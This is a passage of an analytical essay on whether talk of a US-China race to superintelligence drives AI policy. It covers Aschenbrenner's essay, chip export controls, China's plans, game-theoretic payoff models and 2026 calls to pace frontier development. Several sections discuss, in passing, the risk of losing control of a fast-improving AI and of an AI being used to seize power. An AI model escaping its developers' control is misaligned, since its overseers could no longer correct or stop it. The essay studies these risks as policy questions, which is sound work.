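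To detect an effect as small as the one in 2018, researchers would need answers from about 1,200 people for each comparison, which is easy with the public but harder with officials. A sample of 111 officials, split in half, would reliably reveal only an effect about three times as large. Researchers could get around this by using Lundgren and Tallberg's method, in which each person judges several cases, so that a hundred officials give a thousand decisions. It would also be worth asking the officials again a month later, because a single paragraph may have very little effect on people who have heard this language every day for years.

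China would be the hardest place to run such a study. Respondents there may give the answer they think is safe, especially about the armed forces, and the PLA is unlikely to let foreign researchers study its officers. Retired officers and scholars who attend unofficial talks with Americans would be easier to recruit, though they are probably more moderate than serving officers. In the United States, the staff colleges that train mid-career officers would be the obvious place to start, since West Point has already let researchers run experiments on its cadets.

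## Does the promise of a decisive advantage drive the race to superintelligence?

Most of those polls and experiments were about weapons. Since 2024, American officials have also heard a larger claim about frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. According to this claim, companies will soon build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which can do nearly all intellectual work as well as people, and superintelligence will follow. The first country to have superintelligence would gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate all rivals. In the two-state model, a government that believes this expects an enormous gain from racing alone and an enormous loss from falling behind.

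### From an essay to an action plan

The philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote about decisive strategic advantage in *Superintelligence* (2014), a book mostly about how the technology could go wrong. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, turned the idea into a case for racing in his June 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*. He expected superintelligence to give a military advantage "perhaps comparable only with nuclear weapons", and he wanted the United States to get there before China. According to *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, an article on the AI news site Transformer, he called for a trillion-dollar programme of computing and energy. Soon afterwards he started a hedge fund that invests mainly in energy, chips and data centres and now reportedly manages over $1.5 billion, so he profits if other people believe his forecast, though he probably believes it himself.

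Aschenbrenner accepted that superintelligence could be dangerous, but he argued that the danger was another reason to move fast. He wrote that a country with a healthy lead could "cash in" part of it by slowing down at the critical moment to get safety right.

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission urged Congress to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI. A month later, Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, judged that this way of thinking had so far had little influence on military or industrial policy. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, still found relatively little government investment in the most advanced systems.

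The Trump administration then adopted the word "race" and gave it a different meaning. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 has "Winning the Race" on the cover and opens with a race for "global dominance", but most of it is about removing regulations, building data centres faster and getting other countries to use American technology. Several officials doubted that AGI was close. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser, called the idea that it was imminent "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong". David Sacks, who led AI policy, said that winning meant "the world runs on the American technology stack". A country that comes second in this contest for market share does not lose its independence.

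### The same slogan for opposite policies

In October 2022 the Biden administration restricted China's access to advanced chips and the equipment for making them. Aschenbrenner's essay came out twenty months later, so it cannot have caused these controls, and the 2021 commission on AI had already recommended tighter controls on chipmaking equipment. But Transformer's article, a companion to an April 2026 paper by Cambridge researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and three co-authors, connects the controls to early fears about AGI. The officials it credits include Jason Matheny, who had studied threats to human survival at Oxford and worked for the 2021 commission. After ChatGPT came out in November 2022, senior officials took up the idea of a decisive strategic advantage and began treating the goal of keeping China from reaching AGI first as central to their AI policy.

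This is the strongest case that the claim influenced a major decision, although most of the evidence concerns who worked with whom and what they later told reporters. Transformer's main funder, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), also funded some of the think tanks that the article credits with shaping Biden's policy. The article criticizes that policy, so the funding does not seem to have softened its coverage.

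Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, a leading AI company, supported the controls. In October 2024 he wrote that democracies should use AI to achieve "robust military superiority" while restricting their rivals' access to chips. He said this could lead to an "eternal 1991", a reference to the year the Soviet Union collapsed. Nvidia, which makes the chips, called the controls "misguided" and argued that America wins by "sharing our technologies with the world". Sacks agreed because he thought it was better for Chinese AI to run on American chips than for China to learn to make its own.

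Trump's policy went back and forth. Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025) reports that his administration let Nvidia resume selling its H20 chip to China, which angered many national security experts. The administration later allowed sales of the H200 under certain conditions. *US still pinning down AI approach* (Hess, 2026) reports that in August 2026 the White House was considering a ban on Chinese open models, which anyone can download and run, despite objections from Nvidia and other companies.

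Supporters and opponents of selling chips to China both claim to be helping America win, so that slogan cannot explain which policy a government chooses. Business interests explain the companies' positions better, since Nvidia loses sales under the controls and Anthropic gains protection from Chinese competitors. The slogan probably limits what people in Washington can say. Few of them would defend chip sales by arguing that trade might improve relations with China.

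By contrast, nearly all the lobbying on regulation has opposed it. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg told senators that restricting technologies such as facial recognition would put the United States behind Chinese competitors. In 2023 the AI Now Institute, a research group, described companies and security officials using the race with China to argue against antitrust and privacy rules. In 2024 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website claiming that a California bill on safety testing would "let China take the lead on AI". OpenAI's 2025 advice to the White House mentions China more than 30 times, in support of every proposal, including looser copyright rules for training data.

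Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, calls this bargain the "Regulation Sacrifice". Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, identifies three premises behind it:

1. A burst of speed gives a country a lasting lead.
2. Safety rules slow companies down a lot.
3. The gain in security from moving faster outweighs the risks.

He rejects all three. His best evidence is against the first, since the performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from 9 percent to 2 percent in thirteen months. These are test scores, and a company could keep a stronger model to itself, but the narrowing is hard to reconcile with a lasting lead. He is less convincing on the second. He credits environmental rules with creating Tesla and the Chinese carmaker BYD, but even if that is right, rules on car exhaust are weak evidence about the effects of rules on AI. His account of China supports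 a better argument, which is that China has stayed close behind while regulating its own companies. Regulators there dropped a licensing requirement from their 2023 rules on generative AI, but they still demand security assessments and registration of algorithms.

It is harder to show that the race argument caused deregulation. Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on his first day in office, the same day that the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model. Sacks then said that DeepSeek's success proved Trump right, but that success came after the decision and so cannot have been the reason for it. Congress also resisted the argument in 2025. Supporters of a ten-year ban on state AI laws warned about China, and the House passed the ban, but it did not become law.

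### Is China trying to build superintelligence?

The American argument for racing depends on China trying to build superintelligence before anyone else. China wants to lead in AI, and its government announced in 2017 that it aimed to be a world leader by 2030. Xi Jinping told the Politburo in April 2025 that AI was "a strategic technology". But a country can want to lead in AI without trying to be the first to build superintelligence.

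China's official documents contain little sign of a race to superintelligence. The AI+ Initiative, the country's most comprehensive plan for AI, aims to use it across industries to strengthen the economy and cope with an ageing population. Transformer reports that the plan does not mention AGI or superintelligence. China's economic planners have compared AI to steam engines, electricity and the internet. The long Five-Year Plan of March 2026 does contain one cautious phrase on the subject, a promise to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence".

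Lu Chuanying, a Chinese scholar who contributed to Xiao, Sun and colleagues' *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Tsinghua University report, writes that Chinese strategy documents do not explicitly use the concept of AGI. This is too strong, because the Five-Year Plan uses the term, although the Chinese translates more directly as "general-purpose AI" and sounds less momentous. Lu plays down the goal but still assumes that China is heading towards AGI by its own path, in which the state builds computing networks and spreads AI through the economy.

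Chinese companies are more open about their ambitions. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu AI and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI, and Eddie Wu of Alibaba has announced a plan to reach superintelligence, with more than $53 billion of investment. James Pethokoukis of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, used Wu's plan to argue that a ban on superintelligence would "hand an enormous advantage to China".

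American companies are spending far more than Chinese ones, with hundreds of billions of dollars going to data centres. But Transformer understates Chinese spending by comparing the roughly $2 billion raised by Zhipu with Microsoft's $13 billion investment in OpenAI. Zhipu is a small company, and Alibaba alone plans to spend four times as much as Microsoft has put into OpenAI.

The Chinese government has also made no move to gather the country's computing power in one place, which a state effort to build superintelligence would probably need. This is fairly good evidence that no such effort is under way, because it would be hard to hide. Katzke and Futerman point out that foreign governments could watch its energy use, construction, supply chains and staff. Ó hÉigeartaigh concluded that the story of a Chinese race for superintelligence was "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated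 actors".

People who think the race is real can reasonably reply that a company might build superintelligence without a government plan and Beijing could then take it over. China could also steal an American model. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who oppose racing, report that leading AI companies are thought to be at level 2 or 3 on a five-level security scale, and that only level 5 would stop a determined state.

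The hardest objection for the sceptics to answer comes from their own evidence. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, told Transformer that China's strategy suits a country with fewer advanced chips and less capital. If so, US chip controls may be part of the reason China is not racing, and China might start if Washington lifted them. A government that took China's present restraint as proof of its intentions could find out too late that China had only lacked the chips and money to race.

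This is a serious argument, but it would justify racing against almost any capable rival, whatever that rival was doing. British officials reasoned this way about German shipyards in 1909 and badly overestimated the German fleet. On present evidence, China is trying hard to catch up in AI but is not organising itself to reach superintelligence first. American policy could change that. *The Real Stakes of the AI Race*, by the think tank Rhodium Group, describes a "snowball effect" in which American controls lead a cornered China to look for leverage, possibly over Taiwan.

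### Does racing defeat itself?

Katzke and Futerman argue that racing would be a mistake even if superintelligence did give a decisive advantage. They accept two premises of the case for racing: that superintelligence would bring military dominance, and that governments understand this and want above all to survive. They then ask what a rival would do.

If China expected an American project to end Chinese independence, it would have good reason to attack the data centres before the project finished. The United States could avoid an attack only if China did not understand what was at stake, the project stayed secret, or China thought it could win. In the first case, China would not be racing either. Secrecy is unlikely for a project of that scale. In the third case, the race would be so close that neither side could slow down for safety without risking defeat. China might also steal the technology,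 which would erase the American lead. If it can't, it will be more tempted to attack.

They see two further dangers. A decisive lead would require AI to improve extremely fast, because otherwise rivals would have time to catch up, and AI is hardest to control when it improves that fast. Whoever controlled a system able to defeat every foreign army could also use it to overthrow their own government, so an American victory might end American democracy.

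Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum start from a prisoner's dilemma and change its payoffs. They first lower the payoff when both sides race, to account for war, accidents and misuse. Then they lower the payoff for racing alone, because they doubt that a lead would bring dominance, since an AI that dominates today's systems might not dominate systems only slightly worse than itself. The table also includes Katzke and Futerman's numbers.

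| One state's payoff | Case for racing | After adding the dangers | After doubting the advantage | Katzke and Futerman |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 3 | 3 | 3 | 10 |
| It races alone | 4 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| It holds back alone | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Adding the dangers does not stop the race, because each state still does better by racing whatever the other does. The third column comes closer to stopping it, but still favours racing. If the rival holds back, a state gets 3 either way, and if the rival races, it gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. So a state that sees any chance that its rival will race should race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say that only the order of the numbers matters, so other numbers in the same order would give the same result.

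Their case therefore depends on their other arguments, that racing makes a rival more likely to race and that a state can discourage its rival from racing in other ways, such as agreements or threats of sabotage. They also leave open whether a state should race against a rival that is certain to race, partly because extinction might be much worse than defeat.

Katzke and Futerman's payoffs form a stag hunt that heavily favours restraint. With a payoff of 10 for mutual restraint, a state should hold back unless it thinks the other is more than about 89 percent likely to race. Katzke and Futerman also give an example in which restraint fails. In it, American leaders see a 10 percent chance of losing control of a superintelligence they build, and a 20 percent chance that China will build one if they do not. If they considered Chinese dominance as bad as extinction, they would build it.

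In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) calculate how much worse than defeat a catastrophe must seem before states hold back. In their model, two states each choose to race or pause. If a state that races wins, there is a 15 percent chance of catastrophe for everyone. A state that pauses creates no such risk but is slower. Winning safely is worth 1, and losing is worth 0 if the winner takes everything. A catastrophe is worth −C, so a C of 2 means that catastrophe is twice as far below defeat as victory is above it. Their formulas give these thresholds for two equally capable states:

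| Situation | C above which both can agree to pause | C above which each pauses whatever the other does |
|---|---|---|
| Winner takes all, little uncertainty | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Winner takes all, more uncertainty | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| Loser keeps 30 percent, little uncertainty | 0.8 | 5.9 |

Below the first threshold, both states race. Between the two thresholds, they are in a stag hunt, where each pauses if it trusts the other to pause. A government that thinks defeat is as bad as extinction has a C of 0 and races in all three situations.

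The table shows how language could matter. If leaders who thought the loser would keep 30 percent come to believe that the winner will take everything, the harm from a catastrophe needed for a pause doubles from 0.8 to 1.6. States are also more willing to pause when they are unsure whether anyone can build superintelligence, so confident forecasts that it is coming encourage racing. Aschenbrenner's essay claims both that superintelligence is coming soon and that the winner will dominate.

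The model makes a pause look easier than it would be. In the model, a state that pauses runs no risk of catastrophe and can still win, so "pause" means careful development rather than a halt. Each state also knows how bad the other thinks a catastrophe would be, and the game ends when one of them succeeds. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge most of these limits. Two of the seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group with an interest in the result.

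Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, argue that a racing country could lose the race, start a war or lose control of its own AI. They also criticise Aschenbrenner's plan for assuming that China would neither attack while America pulled ahead nor refuse the safety rules America then imposed. But they doubt that a nuclear power would go to war over data centres, partly because its leaders may regard superintelligence as science fiction. That weakens the case for Katzke and Futerman's first danger, though leaders who think superintelligence is science fiction also have little reason to race. Dung is an author of three of these four papers, so they are less independent than they look.

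The two sides accept many of the same premises. Aschenbrenner agrees that superintelligence could be decisive and dangerous, but he does not think America can rely on China to hold back. His critics think the two countries could trust each other or use inspections instead, and that a lead would be too small to leave enough time for safety work. Officials such as Krishnan reject the more basic premise that AGI is coming soon, which removes the reason to fear losing control of it and also the strongest reason to race.

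### Would the advantage be decisive?

James Fearon doubts that even superintelligence could defeat a nuclear power. According to Rendall and colleagues, he argues in *One Does Not Simply Dismiss the Nuclear Revolution* (2025), an essay in a RAND collection, that a state whose submarines or missile launchers were in danger could find countermeasures that superintelligence would struggle to overcome. New ideas would also have to go through procurement and production before they changed an army.

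If he is right, the country that comes second keeps its deterrent and its independence. That removes much of the reason to race, and much of China's reason to attack an American project. The danger of losing control of AI would remain. Fearon tends to discount that danger because nobody can define something they cannot yet conceive of. Rendall and colleagues answer that viruses were hard to conceive of before modern medicine, yet biological weapons are real.

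Fearon's argument may not reassure governments anyway, since even huge arsenals did not reassure the superpowers. Rendall and colleagues point out that a state might be quick to fire in a crisis even if its fear of a first strike was groundless.

Sarah Kreps, a political scientist at Cornell, takes the opposite view in the same collection. She argues in *Racing toward Clarity* (2025) that building AGI faster could make relations between nuclear powers more stable. Rendall and colleagues cite her for the idea that AGI might be less prone than people to the errors of judgement that lead to war. Another argument for speed is that the years before AGI may be the most dangerous, because no government knows what its rivals will soon be able to do, and a faster transition would shorten this period. But speed also leaves less time for inspections, agreements and safety research, and a state that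 is falling behind has more reason to panic if it has months rather than years to react. Kreps's argument is strongest if AGI arrives in several countries at about the same time and does what its owners want.

### Warnings that slow, and warnings that speed up

People who say superintelligence will be decisive often also say it could kill everyone. That warning has sometimes led to restraint. In March 2023 more than 30,000 people, including Elon Musk, signed a letter calling for a six-month pause on training the most powerful AI systems. Two months later the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed a statement comparing the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war. Governments set up AI safety institutes within a year, but the companies did not pause.

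In 2026 the warnings came from inside the companies. More than 1,100 AI company employees signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter of 28 July, to ask the US government to back an international effort to develop tools that could "deliberately pace" automated AI development. In September Amodei said that the industry should slow down so that safety measures could catch up, and Musk, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported him.

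In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei proposed laws that would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the labs, and would let the government block risky training. Under his proposal, companies would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before letting a much stronger model help build the next one. He opposes a general pause.

Some of these people had done a lot to spread the idea of a race. Altman told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in government money. One of the officials later concluded that this was a sales pitch. Amodei told Congress in 2023 that pausing American development would hand power to the country's adversaries. Alexandr Wang, who then ran Scale AI, bought a full-page advertisement in January 2025 telling Trump that "America Must Win the AI War".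 Later that year he and Eric Schmidt joined the safety researcher Dan Hendrycks in warning that a race in which officials tolerated a large risk of losing control would be "global Russian roulette".

These positions may be consistent. Aschenbrenner argued that a country should build a lead and then use the extra time for safety work, and Amodei may think his wait of two or three months is short enough for American companies to stay ahead. But the lead comes partly from chip controls and talk of military superiority, which give China reasons to hurry. Warnings can also create competitors. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI partly because they were alarmed by its speed, and their company is now one of its main rivals.

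Trump answered the September call by invoking China. *Trump downplays AI curbs as US races China for tech lead* (ChinaTechNews, September 2026) quotes him saying that the United States was ahead and that "whoever wins AI wins". *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) reports that he and his allies called the warnings overblown or self-serving. Sacks later called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that big companies want rules that keep out smaller ones. Critics of the companies make the same complaint, and it could be true even if the dangers are real.

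Trump seems to accept limits on AI as long as they are voluntary and do not depend on Beijing. In May he and Xi agreed to start official talks on AI. In June he signed an order asking companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess frontier models before release (Cameron, 2026, *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance*). Around the start of October he rejected calls to work with China on AI safety, despite progress at a summit with Xi, but he also announced a voluntary accord with the leaders of six American companies (The Star, 2026, *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety*).

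His language has probably made Chinese restraint harder too. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, was in Shanghai when the Action Plan came out. A Chinese participant at a meeting there said the plan's opening line made things very hard for people in China arguing for safety rules.

### Companies racing each other

American AI companies would probably be moving fast even if nobody in Washington worried about China. They compete with each other for customers, investors, researchers and computing power, and a company that falls behind loses all of these. OpenAI and its rivals released most of their early breakthroughs before officials talked about a decisive strategic advantage, and private investors have paid for nearly all of the work. In an essay in the Bennett School of Public Policy's *Reimagining the AI Arms Race* (2026), the historian of war Lawrence Freedman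 similarly argues that domestic pressures drive states into such competitions as much as any real geopolitical need.

Commercial rivalry explains the speed of the race to superintelligence better than fear of China does. The companies began racing without a government programme, and they describe the danger from China in whatever way suits their products. But belief in a decisive advantage may explain some of the investment, since an investor who expects one company to own the most powerful technology in history will tolerate large losses first.

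Rivalry between companies does not explain why the government has not slowed them down. If companies would all prefer a slower pace but fear losing business by slowing down alone, they need somebody to impose limits on all of them at once. In September 2026 the heads of several leading companies said they wanted to slow down together, but President Trump, who could have helped them do it, refused because of China. The language of a race seems to have had an effect of its own here, though Trump also dislikes regulation, and several technology companies and their leaders had each given $1 million to his inauguration fund. The companies may have supported a slowdown publicly because they expected him to refuse.

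Amodei's proposed wait could help test this. Congress could impose it on every American company without asking Beijing for anything, and a delay of two or three months would not let China overtake American models if they are far enough ahead. If the companies lobbied against the wait, their rivalry would look like the main obstacle. If they supported it and the White House blocked it, citing China, the case against the race language would be much stronger.
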